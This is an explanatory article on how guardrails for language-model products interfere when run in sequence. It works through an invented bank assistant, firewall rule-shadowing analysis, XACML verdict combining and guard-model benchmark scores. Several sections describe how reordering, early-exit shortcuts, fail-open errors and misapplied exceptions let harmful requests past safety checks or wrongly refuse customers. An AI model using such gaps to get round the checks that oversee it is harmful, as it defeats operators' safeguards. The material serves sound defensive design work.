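# Interaction failures between guardrails run in sequence

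## What a guardrail stack is and how its stages interfere

In AI engineering, a guardrail is a component outside a model's own training that inspects, changes or stops a request, a response or an action. Companies that put a language model in front of customers usually run several in a row, for example a filter for forbidden strings, then a program that removes personal data, then classifiers that check the model's input and output, and finally a member of staff who reviews doubtful cases. Each guardrail in the sequence is a stage, and the stages, their order, their thresholds and the rules for combining their verdicts make up the stack. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes industrial practice as having converged on this layered design, with assurances that are mostly empirical. Operators rarely have a proof of how their stack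 will perform beyond the cases they have tried.

Interaction failures come from combining stages. A stack can pass a harmful request that one of its stages would have blocked if run alone, or refuse a customer whom no single stage would have refused. Testing the stages one at a time reveals neither failure.

### Where guardrails sit and what they return

Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, treat a guardrail as a function. The model M turns a prompt x into an answer M(x), the guardrail G takes that answer, and the user receives G(M(x)). The notation makes the separation plain: an operator can replace G without touching M. It only covers guardrails that act after the model, though, and products offer more positions than that. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails library, has five: before the model, on the documents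 a system retrieves, on the course of a conversation, around tool calls, and after the model. (A tool call is the model's request to run some other piece of software, such as a balance lookup.)

A guardrail's position determines which traffic reaches it. In OpenAI's kit for building agents, one agent can hand work to another. An input guardrail runs only for the first agent in the chain, and an output guardrail runs only for the agent that produces the final answer, so an agent in the middle can call a tool without triggering either. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore advises developers who need to check every tool call to put the check next to the tool that has the side effect.

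Each stage returns a verdict: allow, block, modify (pass on a changed version), escalate (send the request to a further check, often a person) or error. Researchers use different sets of verdicts. The rule engine that Yang (2026) tested on agents' actions in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* returns allow, warn, block or review. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a guardrail on tool calls can pass a call, block it, or send the agent corrective feedback so that it tries again. Once the retries run out, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and sends a human an alert with the whole history attached.

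The easiest verdict to forget is an error, which occurs when a classifier times out or returns something that the next program cannot parse. Microsoft advises developers who use its content filter to check that the result contains no error object. The operator then has to decide whether the stage should let the request through, which is called failing open, or block it, which is called failing closed. MITRE lists failing open in its public catalogue of software weaknesses and traces it to designers who want to "fail functional" and keep support costs down. For agents that do security work, OpenAI recommends failing closed if a review times out.

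*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that a deployed system can behave quite differently from the model evaluated in isolation, because guardrails block, rewrite and trigger retries. A guardrail can also behave quite differently once there are other guardrails around it.

### A bank's support assistant

Take an invented bank whose support assistant answers questions and drafts letters but cannot move money. Five guardrails surround the model.

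| Stage | What it does | Verdicts, besides error |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern filter | Compares the message with a list of forbidden strings, including account numbers from past scams | allow, block |
| Redactor | Replaces every account number with a placeholder | allow, modify |
| Input classifier | Scores the message from 0 to 1 for signs of fraud or abuse | allow, escalate, block |
| *(the model writes a reply)* | | |
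| Output classifier | Scores the reply in the same way | allow, escalate, block |
| Human review | A member of staff decides the cases that a classifier escalates | allow, modify, block |

The parts in this example have real counterparts. *Fence* (2026) reports on small language models used as input guardrails in internal financial applications to catch off-topic requests and prompt injection (text that tries to override a system's instructions). Microsoft's hosted OpenAI service runs both the prompt and the model's reply through several classifiers. The scores that follow are made up. The bank's classifiers block at 0.8 or higher and escalate from 0.6 up to 0.8, and a block from any stage is final.

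A customer writes that someone has stolen her card and is trying to empty account 30471182, and asks how to stop them. The pattern filter finds no match and allows the message. The redactor replaces the account number with a placeholder, which is a modify verdict. The words "stolen" and "empty" raise the input classifier's score to 0.55, still below its threshold. The model explains how to freeze a card, the output classifier allows the reply, and the customer receives it without human review.

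Another customer wants a short, friendly letter asking an elderly aunt to move her savings into account 55120936. The wording isn't suspicious, but the bank's fraud team added the account number to the pattern filter's list after an earlier scam. The filter blocks the request and ends the sequence, so the redactor, the classifiers and the model never run. Ending the sequence early like this is called short-circuiting. It is usually sensible, since there is little reason to run a model on a request that the stack has already refused. A rejection by the input guardrails in NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* also stops all further processing.

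### Order, short-circuiting and shared state

Suppose the bank's privacy team reasonably wants to keep account numbers out of the pattern filter's logs, so it moves the redactor to the front. The letter to the aunt now reaches the filter with a placeholder where the number was, and the filter finds nothing. The input classifier scores the polite family letter 0.1, the model writes it, and the customer types the number back in. This is a gap, meaning a harmful request that passes because of how the operator combined the stages. The redactor removed what it should have, and the filter would still catch the number in any text that contained it.

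Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give a condition that rules this out. Combining controls is safe, they write, only if the state that one component checks is the state that the next one uses. For two deterministic controls in a row, it is enough that

$$\Gamma \wedge G_i \models A_{i+1}$$

where $\Gamma$ stands for the assumptions about the environment, $G_i$ for what the first control guarantees, and $A_{i+1}$ for what the second one assumes. Whenever the environment is as expected and the first control has done its job, the second control's assumption must hold. In the rearranged bank the redactor guarantees that the text contains no account numbers, and the filter's list of scam accounts is useful only on the assumption that it does. An engineer could find that contradiction on paper, before any test.

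Order does not always matter. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) replayed saved guardrail verdicts in every order and got the same set of accepted requests each time, although the number of calls and the failures that the sequence reached changed. The accepted set should stay the same when the verdicts are fixed and a request needs every stage's approval. Order starts to matter when a stage changes what a later one receives, or when an early verdict keeps a later stage from running.

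Stopping early is fairly safe after a block but much riskier after an allow. Suppose the bank wants faster answers, so it lets any message that contains a stock question, such as how to replace a lost card, skip the classifiers. A message that pairs the stock question with a request for a text impersonating the bank then goes straight to the model, even though the input classifier would have scored it 0.9.

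The other source of trouble is shared state, meaning scores, labels, counters or history that one stage writes and another reads. Suppose the pattern filter also adds 0.3 to a running risk score whenever a message contains a phrase common in fraud, and the input classifier adds its own score to that total before applying the 0.8 threshold. The customer with the stolen card now scores 0.3 + 0.55 = 0.85, and the bank refuses her. Either stage alone would have let her through, but the stack counted the same few words twice. This is called double-blocking, which means refusing or penalising legitimate use because several stages react to the same harmless feature.

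Stages can also interfere when they run at the same time. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* recommends parallel execution for guardrails that do not depend on shared state, but warns that input guardrails that rewrite the text can produce wrong results in parallel because the outcome depends on timing.

Error policies also interact. Suppose one engineer sets the input classifier to fail open because the output classifier should catch whatever gets through, and another sets the output classifier to fail open because the input classifier has already checked the request. Each choice is defensible as long as the other classifier is running, but if both run on the same server, one outage disables both and lets traffic through unchecked.

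### Feature interaction

Telephone engineers met this problem decades ago and named it feature interaction. A feature is functionality added to a base service, such as call forwarding added to plain calls. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, defines an interaction as any way features modify or influence another feature in defining what the whole system does.

One of Zave's examples has almost the same fault as the bank's misplaced redactor. Bob forwards all his calls to Carol, who blocks all calls from Alice. When Alice calls Bob, the forwarding feature sends the call to Carol and changes the caller's address to Bob's, because Bob is responsible for that leg of the call. Carol's phone rings even though both features work, because forwarding overwrote the address that blocking needed.

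Zave argues that many interactions are good and criticizes most of the literature for assuming the opposite. Guardrails also have good interactions. For example, a redactor is there to affect later stages, as when it keeps a customer's account number from the model. The task is to detect interactions and tell the good from the bad, which can be a matter of judgement. Zave also explains that the problem persists because features are popular for being easy to add, while combining them silently introduces interactions.

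*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents. Its example is a calendar assistant that can list events, change them and send email. When a user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting, the assistant moves the meeting and emails the colleagues, revealing the reason for the appointment. Reading the calendar and sending an email were each acceptable on their own, but the leak occurred because data flowed from the calendar tool to the email tool.

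### A weak stage or a bad combination

Testing each stage alone on the original text shows whether a failure comes from the interaction between stages. If a harmful request passes the stack but at least one stage would have blocked it alone, the fault is in the combination. If no stage would have blocked it alone, the stages are too weak. The bank then needs a better classifier, and rearranging the ones it has is unlikely to help. The same test works on refusals. If the input classifier alone had given the stolen-card message 0.85, that would be an ordinary false alarm, which the bank would fix by retraining the classifier or changing its threshold.

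Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, ran this kind of comparison on updates to an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools. They tested each request on the original agent, with each of two updates alone, and with both together. They kept only the cases in which the original agent was safe and each update alone left it safe and useful, so any violation with both updates had to come from combining them. In the simulated banking tasks of AgentDojo, a test suite for agents, 22 of 157 such pairs failed. On a much broader benchmark, 19 of 1,243 failed. They also found 18 unsafe triples in which every update and every pair was safe, so checking pairs alone would have missed these failures.

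Those rates do not carry over to guardrails, because the parts were updates to the agent itself. The design can still be used, but the comparison must start from what each stage blocks alone, because a harmful request is already unsafe without guardrails.

### Why operators stack guardrails anyway

Stacking guardrails applies an old idea from safety engineering called defence in depth. A system has several protections, each meant to be enough on its own, so that it stays safe if some of them fail. The protections are usually pictured as a row of Swiss cheese slices, where an accident happens only when the holes line up.

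Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate how much the risk left by several safeguards depends on whether they fail together. They write about methods for aligning AI systems, but the arithmetic is general. A single safeguard that fails one time in a hundred leaves a risk of 1%. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten leave a risk of one in ten billion if their failures are independent. If the ten always fail together, the risk is 10%, ten times the risk with the single safeguard.

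A real stack's combined miss rate depends on which of these cases it resembles. In Wang and colleagues' notation, two stages with miss events $M_1$ and $M_2$ both miss with probability $\Pr(M_1)\Pr(M_2 \mid M_1)$, so the second stage helps only by catching what the first one misses. It may fail to do that even if its accuracy over all requests is excellent. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, stress that operators have to verify that the second stage catches these misses and cannot infer it from two mechanisms looking different. Yang found that multiplying the stages' individual miss rates estimated the combined rate fairly well for a rule layer paired with an AI judge, but badly for two AI judges.

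A harmful request gets through only if every stage misses it, but one mistaken stage can turn a customer away. Five stages that each independently refuse 2% of legitimate requests together refuse about 9.6%. If all five refuse the same 2%, the total stays at 2%. Overlapping mistakes undermine the security case for stacking, but they reduce wrongful refusals when any single stage can block a request. They cause double-blocking when the stack instead adds up the stages' reactions, as the bank's running score did.

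Adding a stage can remove many more lawful approvals than wrong ones. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, a second guardrail placed behind one built on the language model Qwen3.5-27B removed one wrong approval and 171 lawful ones. Five of those 171 were lost because the second guardrail returned no usable response, rather than because it blocked them.

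## Setting the order and finding checks that can never fire

A correct check can have no effect because an earlier check has already decided every case it covers. Network engineers know this problem from firewalls, which filter traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. Each firewall rule has a condition, such as a range of source addresses, and a decision, either accept or deny. The firewall compares each packet, a small unit of network traffic, with its list of rules from the top down and applies the decision of the first rule that matches. If no rule matches, it applies a default decision, which is deny on many firewalls.

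*FIREMAN* (Yuan, Mai and colleagues, 2006) gives a two-line example. The first line accepts all outgoing traffic from a company's network. The second denies outgoing traffic from one part of that network to a port that the MyDoom worm used. The second line is correct on its own, but every packet it describes has already matched the first, so the worm's traffic gets out.

Some firewalls apply the last matching rule instead. Zaliva (2009), in *Applying static code analysis to firewall policies*, writes one policy both ways. In the last-match version, a rule that blocks all incoming traffic comes first and a rule that admits traffic to port 22 comes last. The first-match version reverses the order. Copying the last-match list unchanged into a first-match firewall would block all incoming traffic, including traffic to port 22.

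### How two rules can clash

*Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies* (Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues, 2005) defines the standard types of clash, called anomalies. The examples below are made up and assume first-match order.

| Anomaly | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | accept computers 1–100 | deny computers 40–50 | Rule 2 never fires |
| Generalisation | deny computers 40–50 | accept computers 1–100 | Rule 1 makes an exception to rule 2 |
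| Correlation | deny computers 1–50 to any server | accept any computer to server A | For computers 1–50 and server A, the order decides |
| Redundancy | accept computers 40–50 | accept computers 1–100 | Deleting rule 1 changes nothing |

Al-Shaer and colleagues count shadowing and redundancy as errors, although a redundant rule only wastes processing time. They treat generalisation and correlation as warnings, because administrators use them on purpose. The shadowing and generalisation rows contain the same two rules in opposite order, and generalisation is the normal way to write an exception. A program can find the overlap, but only the administrator knows whether it is intended. Yuan and colleagues add that deleting the earlier of two overlapping rules during maintenance can change the decision for packets that match both, even if the other rule stays the same.

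If a broad rule comes before a narrow one and both accept, the narrow one never fires. Al-Shaer and colleagues call this redundancy, while some other researchers call any rule that never fires shadowed, whatever its decision.

### Two firewalls in a row

Large networks often have an outer firewall facing the internet and an inner one around sensitive machines. A packet has to pass both, so the traffic that gets through is the overlap of what each accepts. Al-Shaer and colleagues find four anomalies here too:

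- **Shadowing:** the outer firewall blocks traffic that the inner one accepts.
- **Spurious traffic:** the outer firewall lets in traffic that the inner one blocks.
- **Redundancy:** the inner firewall blocks traffic that the outer one has already blocked.
- **Correlation:** two partly overlapping rules, one in each firewall, together produce a policy that neither states.

Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, treat only one item on this list as a definite error. That item is an accept rule for traffic that an outer firewall already blocks, because someone who writes an explicit accept rule presumably wants the traffic to arrive. They expect an inner firewall to be stricter than an outer one, and they regard blocking the same traffic twice as good practice in case the outer firewall fails.

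In *Aggregating and Deploying Network Access Control Policies*, Alfaro, Cuppens and Cuppens-Boulahia (2008) agree that administrators sometimes deliberately duplicate a block on an inner firewall, but they want their tool to report it anyway. If the inner copy fires, one of the two firewalls must be malfunctioning. Guardrail operators can likewise keep a backup check that should never fire and treat any hit as a warning about the stage before it.

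Like guardrail stacks, many networks mix different kinds of check. Valenza, Basile and colleagues (2017), in *Classification and Analysis of Communication Protection Policy Anomalies*, extended the analysis to clashes between different security technologies. In one example, an IT manager requires the inspection of all internet traffic while a security manager encrypts some of it, so the inspection cannot work. They also asked administrators of three skill levels to configure a sample network, and several of the new anomalies appeared in the results.

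### Subtracting earlier rules

*Misconfiguration Management of Network Security Components* (Cuppens, Cuppens-Boulahia and García-Alfaro, 2005) gives an algorithm for finding dead rules in an ordered list. Each rule covers a set of packets. Starting at the top, the algorithm removes the packets each rule covers from every later rule. A rule left with no packets can never fire.

With two attributes, source and destination, each rule is a rectangle. Subtracting an earlier rule A from a later rule B leaves

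$$B \setminus A = \big[(B_s \setminus A_s)\times B_d\big]\ \cup\ \big[(A_s\cap B_s)\times(B_d\setminus A_d)\big]$$

where the subscripts stand for the source and destination ranges. The first bracket holds the packets whose source lies outside A. The second holds those whose source lies inside A but whose destination does not. The two pieces never overlap, which matters later.

Their example has five rules. The last column gives what each rule still decides once the earlier ones have taken their share.

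| Rule | Sources | Destinations | Decision | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1–30 | 20–45 | deny | all of it |
| R2 | 20–60 | 25–35 | accept | sources 31–60 |
| R3 | 40–70 | 20–45 | accept | sources 61–70, and sources 40–60 to destinations 20–24 and 36–45 |
| R4 | 15–45 | 25–30 | deny | nothing |
| R5 | 25–45 | 20–40 | accept | sources 31–39 to destinations 20–24 and 36–40 |

R1 covers R4's sources from 15 to 30, which leaves 31 to 45. The remaining part of R2 covers all of those, so R4 can never fire. Neither R1 nor R2 covers all of R4 on its own, so a tool that compares rules two at a time reports partial overlaps and misses the dead rule. Alfaro and colleagues criticize earlier detection methods for this.

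Redundancy is harder to detect, because subtracting all the rules from one another removes the overlap that shows two rules do the same job. The fuller version of the algorithm therefore starts by subtracting only between rules with opposite decisions. Then it takes each rule in turn and subtracts the later rules that share its decision. If nothing is left, the rule is redundant, because later rules would handle all of its packets the same way. R2 is redundant by this test. After the first phase it covers sources 31–60, of which R5 accepts 31–39 and R3 accepts the rest. The algorithm deletes R2 as redundant and R4 as shadowed, leaving three rules.

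The order in which an administrator acts on those two warnings matters, because R2 is redundant only once R4 is gone. If R2 is deleted while R4 is still in place, legitimate packets from sources 31–39 to destinations 25–30, which R2 had been accepting, fall through to R4 and are denied.

Yuan and colleagues reach the same result in a single pass. Their tool keeps two running sets as it reads the list, the packets accepted so far (A) and the packets denied so far (D). When all packets I can arrive, the ones still available to rule j in a simple list are

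$$R_j = I \setminus (A_j \cup D_j)$$

A rule that matches no packet in this remainder can never fire, and the running sets show why. In the five-rule list, R4 is a deny rule. R1 has already denied some of the packets R4 matches, which is harmless, but R2 has accepted the rest, which come from sources 31–45. If R4 was meant to block those packets, the firewall is wrongly letting them through. Because the set of possible packets is finite and the rules are exact, Yuan and colleagues can prove that the method finds every anomaly of the types they define and raises no false alarms about them.

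### Rewriting the list so that order stops mattering

What is left after subtraction is a list of pieces that never overlap. Every packet matches at most one of them, so an administrator could shuffle the list without changing a single decision. Cuppens and colleagues state this as a theorem, along with a guarantee that the new list treats every packet as the old one did. In the example the shortest disjoint version is:

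- deny sources 1–30 to destinations 20–45
- accept sources 40–70 to destinations 20–45
- accept sources 31–39 to destinations 20–40

If the firewall denies by default, the first line can go as well, and two accept rules do the work of the original five.

Things do not always get shorter. In the worst case, n rules with p attributes turn into

$$1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^{n-1} = \frac{p^n - 1}{p - 1}$$

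rules. Ten rules with five attributes could become about 2.4 million. Cuppens and colleagues stayed far from this limit in their experiments, which used simulated rule lists, and they explain why real lists should too. Usually only the source and destination addresses overlap in complicated ways, while protocols and port numbers are either equal or completely different. A disjoint list can still be harder to read. "Everything except these ten machines" is one exception and one general rule in first-match form, and an administrator can see the reason for it at a glance.

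### Errors in real firewalls

The best-known field data come from *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2004), which examined configurations from 2000 and 2001 for 37 Check Point firewalls with between 5 and 2,671 rules. The study looked for 12 errors that any outside auditor would object to, such as admitting every kind of service from the internet, and did not measure how often rules hide one another. Nine of the 12 errors appeared in more than half of the firewalls, and only one firewall had just a single error.

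More complex firewalls had more errors. Wool scored complexity by adding the numbers of rules, named network objects and pairs of network interfaces. The expected number of errors was roughly 1.5 plus the natural logarithm of that score, so about 6 for a score of 100 and 8 for a score of 1,000. Every firewall with a score above 100 had at least four errors.

Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, repeated the 2004 study with 84 configurations from 2003 to 2005, this time from two manufacturers, and checked for 36 possible errors. More than 60% of the firewalls had a rule that allowed any service to any destination. On a new complexity measure, the expected number of errors was 14 for a firewall scoring 1,000 and 22 for one scoring 10,000. The 2004 study had found fewer errors in newer software versions, but the later study did not. Wool attributes the earlier improvement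 to better default settings, which did not improve the rules that administrators write themselves.

Both samples are small and come from organisations that paid for a firewall audit, which may have selected for badly configured firewalls. Wool also cofounded the company that sells the auditing software. The link with complexity does not show that administrators write worse rules in long lists, because each error counts once however many rules cause it, and a longer list has more chances to contain at least one rule of each bad type. The most important limitation for ordering is that Wool counted rules that are too permissive, and neither study reports how many rules were shadowed.

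There is little evidence on that narrower point. Yuan and colleagues ran their tool on three firewall configurations from company and university networks and found real mistakes, and the administrators then corrected some of them. *Provably Secure Networks* (2017) describes a university firewall that had about 2,983 rules in November 2013, more than the largest in Wool's 2004 sample, but gives no error count for it. The detection methods were also slow to spread. Valenza and colleagues wrote in 2017 that commercial tools rarely included them, with some Cisco routers as the notable exception.

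### From firewall rules to guardrails

A guardrail stack in which any block is final works like a series of firewalls, because a request has to pass every stage. The anomaly to worry about, which Yuan and colleagues single out, is a rule that allows requests an earlier stage has already blocked.

The bank from the introduction could easily create a check that can never fire. Its staff notice that customers who report scams keep getting refused, so they change the input classifier to allow messages that quote a scammer's account number to report it. But the pattern filter still runs first and blocks every message that contains a listed number, so the new exception never fires. Tests of the classifier alone will pass even though the bank still refuses these customers.

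If an allow verdict ends the sequence, the stack behaves like a single first-match list. The bank's shortcut for stock questions, which let a message skip the classifiers, has the same structure as the rule that let out the MyDoom traffic. In both cases, a broad accept rule comes first, so later blocks never apply to what it accepts.

Products differ in who decides the order. Agentgateway's *Multi-layered guardrails* lets the operator set it by listing the checks in a configuration file. The page's example runs a pattern check for social security numbers, card numbers and email addresses, then an OpenAI moderation model, then the operator's own service. Cloudera's *Comprehensive Guardrail run sequence* sets a fixed order. Before the model answers, it runs keyword matching, personal-data masking, the operator's own checks, a judge for tool-call results and a judge for the user's message. After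 the model answers, it repeats the masking and the operator's checks, then runs a judge for tool calls or a judge for ordinary replies.

Cloudera's fixed order prevents operators from masking account numbers before the keyword filter has seen them, but it also rules out a different order when they have a good reason for one. Agentgateway lets operators choose the order but leaves them to find any rules that can never fire, which arise easily. In Agentgateway's own example, the pattern check rejects any request that contains an email address, so an instruction in the operator's own service for handling such requests would never apply.

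In Cloudera's sequence, a rule can also fail to fire because the judge for ordinary replies does not run when the model's output is a tool call. If a rule against revealing a customer's balance exists only in that judge, it would not apply when the model puts the balance into a call to an email tool. Yuan and colleagues describe the same fault in networks with several routes, where two paths block a packet and a third lets it in. They advise checking every path that the network's layout allows, even one that traffic rarely takes. For a guardrail stack, that means listing which stages run for each kind of output.

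### Whether cheap checks should go first

Both documented orders put pattern matching ahead of language models, and the obvious reason is to save compute. When a pattern filter blocks a request, the language model doesn't have to run, so the savings depend on how many requests the filter blocks.

Let two stages cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per request and block shares $b_1$ and $b_2$ of all requests when run alone. Running stage 1 first costs $c_1 + (1-b_1)c_2$ on average, and running stage 2 first costs $c_2 + (1-b_2)c_1$. Stage 1 should go first if

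$$\frac{c_1}{b_1} < \frac{c_2}{b_2}$$

The ratio is the cost per blocked request, so a very cheap filter that blocks almost nothing should sometimes run after a more expensive one that blocks a lot.

With plausible numbers, the order of two checks hardly affects the average processing time in ordinary traffic. Suppose a filter takes 1 millisecond and blocks 0.5% of requests, and a classifier takes 50 milliseconds and blocks 5%. Running the filter first takes 50.75 milliseconds on average and running the classifier first takes 50.95, because nearly every request is legitimate and has to go through both. During an attack in which each stage would block half the requests, the averages are 26 and 50.5 milliseconds, so running the filter first nearly halves the time.

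Besides considering cost, operators must place any stage that needs the original text before the stages that rewrite it. If a crude filter runs first, the better classifier behind it never scores the messages that the filter blocks, so the operator cannot see how many of those blocks were mistakes. Sending a small random sample of blocked messages to the later stages, without releasing any answers, would fix this with little extra computation.

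A guardrail stage that only raises alerts can go before the stages that block. There it receives attacks that the blocking stages would otherwise stop first, and the order does not let requests skip the blocking stages, because no request moves on until the last input check has finished. Karoui, Ben Ftima and Ben Ghezala (2013), in *Distributed Firewalls and IDS Interoperability Checking Based on a Formal Approach*, recommend the opposite order for networks and warn that putting alerting components first lets malicious traffic in. Their warning makes sense if the alerting component sits at the edge of the network with nothing in front of it.

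### Overlap between classifiers

Subtraction works on firewalls because every rule matches an exact set of packets. Some checks in a guardrail stack also match an exact set of inputs. If the bank's pattern filter blocks any message containing "gift card", a later entry for "buy a gift card" can never fire, and a short script can find it. Permissions for tool calls, such as a maximum amount or a list of approved recipients, are just as easy to compare.

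The match set of a learned classifier that blocks at 0.8 is every message that scores 0.8 or more. Nobody can write that set down, so the operator can't subtract it from another and has to estimate the overlap by running each stage alone on the same messages and counting what only one of them blocks.

Say the bank does this with 1,000 harmful messages. The pattern filter blocks 120, and the input classifier blocks 118 of those and 600 others. Although the filter adds only two messages, it is still worth keeping if both are polite letters that contain a known scam account, like the one to the elderly aunt, because those are the messages it is meant to catch.

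Even a count of zero unique blocks would not prove that a stage is dead. If a share p of harmful messages would be stopped by that stage alone, the chance that n independently sampled harmful messages include none of them is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a p of about 3/n. If 1,000 harmful messages produce no unique blocks, the true share could still be as high as 0.3%. That bound assumes the sample resembles real traffic, which it may not, because attackers look for messages the sample leaves out.

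Operators of learned classifiers therefore cannot prove that a stage is redundant the way Yuan and colleagues can for firewall rules, and they cannot list exactly which requests would be handled differently if a stage were removed. They also cannot rewrite the stages so that no two match the same request, which would make their order irrelevant. Even a correct finding about redundancy can go out of date, because retraining one classifier can make another stage redundant, or necessary again, without anyone editing a rule.

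### Rules written in ordinary language

Some newer guardrails fall between these two cases. The operator writes a policy in ordinary language, and a guard model reads it together with the conversation. Like a firewall's rule list, the policy has general rules and exceptions, but no fixed procedure, such as first match, determines which rule prevails. The model has to infer that from the wording.

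*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this. Its benchmark has 1,000 conversations, each with three versions of a policy. The first version has about 16 independent rules. The second has about 29 because it adds exceptions, which can waive another rule, and conditional rules, which can make another rule stricter. In one privacy case, a rule requires the chatbot to say that its guidance on using someone's public posts is not legal advice. An exception for users under deadline pressure waives that rule but requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop collecting data until a lawyer approves. The third version has the same kind of structure but uses invented terms, so that a model cannot rely on what it learned in training.

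The model has to name exactly the rules that the conversation breaks, about six on average. In one setup, the model read the whole policy and listed the broken rules. In the other, it judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already selected. The table gives the share of cases in which each model's list was exactly right. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B is a guard model designed to take its policy from the operator, and GPT-5.5 is a general-purpose model.

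| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | In invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The guard model got the whole answer right 38.6% of the time when the rules were separate, but only 2.0% of the time when they affected one another. Judging the rules one at a time raised the lower figure to 42.3%, so much of the difficulty lies in finding and combining the relevant parts of a long policy. Smaller guard models did badly even when they judged rules one at a time. FlexGuard-Qwen3-8B fell from 26.7% on independent rules to 6.2% on dependent ones, and DynaGuard-8B fell from 6.5% to zero.

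An operator can copy the helpful part of this set-up by attaching every exception to the rule it modifies before the guard model sees either. This resembles rewriting a firewall's rules so that they no longer depend on neighbouring rules. A policy with 29 rules then needs 29 judgements instead of one, and the method slightly lowered GPT-5.5's performance on independent rules. More reasoning time also helped GPT-5.5 with dependent rules, but hardly helped with independent ones.

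These percentages overstate how often such a guardrail would make the wrong decision, because a model that finds five of six broken rules fails the test but would still block the reply. Language models wrote the conversations and policies and chose the correct answers by majority vote. Human experts who reviewed a sample agreed with those answers more than 90% of the time, so some labels may be wrong. The makers of several of the tested models have since released stronger ones.

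The kind of mistake matters more to an operator than the exact score. With dependent rules, most models made most of their errors on exceptions. A common error was to apply an exception because of a single phrase, despite context that ruled it out. At the bank, a guard model that makes this error would apply the exception for scam reports to a message that only mentions reporting a scam.

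## Combining verdicts and deciding when processing stops

When a pattern filter blocks a message that two classifiers allow, the operator needs a combining rule to turn the verdicts into one outcome. So far the bank has used "any block wins". The main alternatives are "any allow wins", the first applicable verdict, a majority vote, and a sum of scores compared with a threshold.

Suppose the bank runs every check on three messages, lets no verdict end the sequence and holds back the replies. The stock-question list, which is the shortcut from the introduction, allows a message that contains a known question. The pattern filter blocks a message that matches a pattern. Otherwise, each check returns nothing.

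| Message | Stock-question list | Pattern filter | Input classifier | Output classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam report quoting a listed account | – | block | allow (0.20) | allow (0.10) |
| Stock question plus a request to impersonate the bank | allow | – | block (0.90) | block (0.85) |
| Stolen card | – | – | allow (0.55) | allow (0.35) |

In the sum, a filter match counts as 0.3, and the bank blocks when the total reaches 0.8. The first applicable verdict is the leftmost one.

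| Combining rule | Scam report | Impersonation | Stolen card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any block wins | block | block | allow |
| Any allow wins | allow | allow | allow |
| First applicable | block | allow | allow |
| Majority | allow | block | allow |
| Sum of scores | allow (0.60) | block (1.75) | block (0.90) |

No two rules agree on all three messages. The majority vote gets all three right, but it would fail on the letter to the elderly aunt. That letter produces the same verdicts as the scam report, because the filter matches the account number and both classifiers give the polite wording a low score. The classifiers don't have the filter's list of scam accounts, but they outvote it two to one. Adding scores doesn't help either, since the letter would total about 0.5, less than the honest report. The bank needs a check that can tell a report from a request, because no combining rule can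 replace one.

The first-applicable rule also creates a dead check. The input classifier always returns a verdict, so the output classifier behind it never decides anything.

### XACML's definitions and its treatment of errors

OASIS, an industry standards body, precisely defines several of these rules in XACML, a language for policies about who may use which resource. One component evaluates the policy and another enforces the decision. The decision is Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (no rule covers the request) or Indeterminate (an error prevented an answer).

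XACML also keeps track of what a failed check could have returned. Indeterminate{D} means that it could only have denied, Indeterminate{P} that it could only have permitted, and Indeterminate{DP} that either was possible. The deny-overrides algorithm, which is XACML's "any block wins", uses the first line below that fits:

1. Any Deny gives Deny.
2. Any Indeterminate{DP} gives Indeterminate{DP}.
3. Indeterminate{D} together with a Permit or an Indeterminate{P} gives Indeterminate{DP}.
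4. Indeterminate{D} gives Indeterminate{D}.
5. Any Permit gives Permit.
6. Indeterminate{P} gives Indeterminate{P}.
7. Anything else gives NotApplicable.

At the bank, the pattern filter can only block. If it crashes and the classifiers allow the message, the result is an error under line 3, because the missing verdict might have been a block. The stock-question list can only allow, so if it crashes instead, the message goes through under line 5. Under "any block wins", an operator can safely ignore the failure of a check that never blocks.

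| Combining rule | XACML algorithm | Effect of a failed check |
|---|---|---|
| Any block wins | deny-overrides | As in the list above |
| Any block wins | permit-unless-deny | Counts as a Permit |
| Any allow wins | permit-overrides | The same list with Permit and Deny exchanged |
| Any allow wins | deny-unless-permit | Counts as a Deny |
| First applicable | first-applicable | Evaluation stops with Indeterminate |

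Under "deny-unless-permit", a single Permit overrides any number of Denies, even though the name sounds strict. An operator who wants every block to be final, and a refusal whenever a failed check might have blocked, needs deny-overrides together with what OASIS calls a deny-biased enforcement point. This refuses everything except an explicit Permit, while a permit-biased enforcement point allows everything except an explicit Deny. The basic version leaves the behaviour on errors undefined, so two products could follow the standard and treat the same outage in opposite ways.

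A deny-biased enforcement point also refuses requests that no rule covers. If all the bank's checks were blocklists, the enforcement point would turn away every ordinary customer, because a blocklist that finds no match does not approve the request. OASIS warns that treating "no match" as approval is safe only if the rules recognise every form in which a request can arrive, but web servers accept many spellings of the same address.

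XACML defines no algorithm that takes a majority vote or sums scores, although users can define their own. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor, keeps the algorithms in the table but drops another, which returned an error whenever more than one policy applied.

### Blocking at the first match or adding up points

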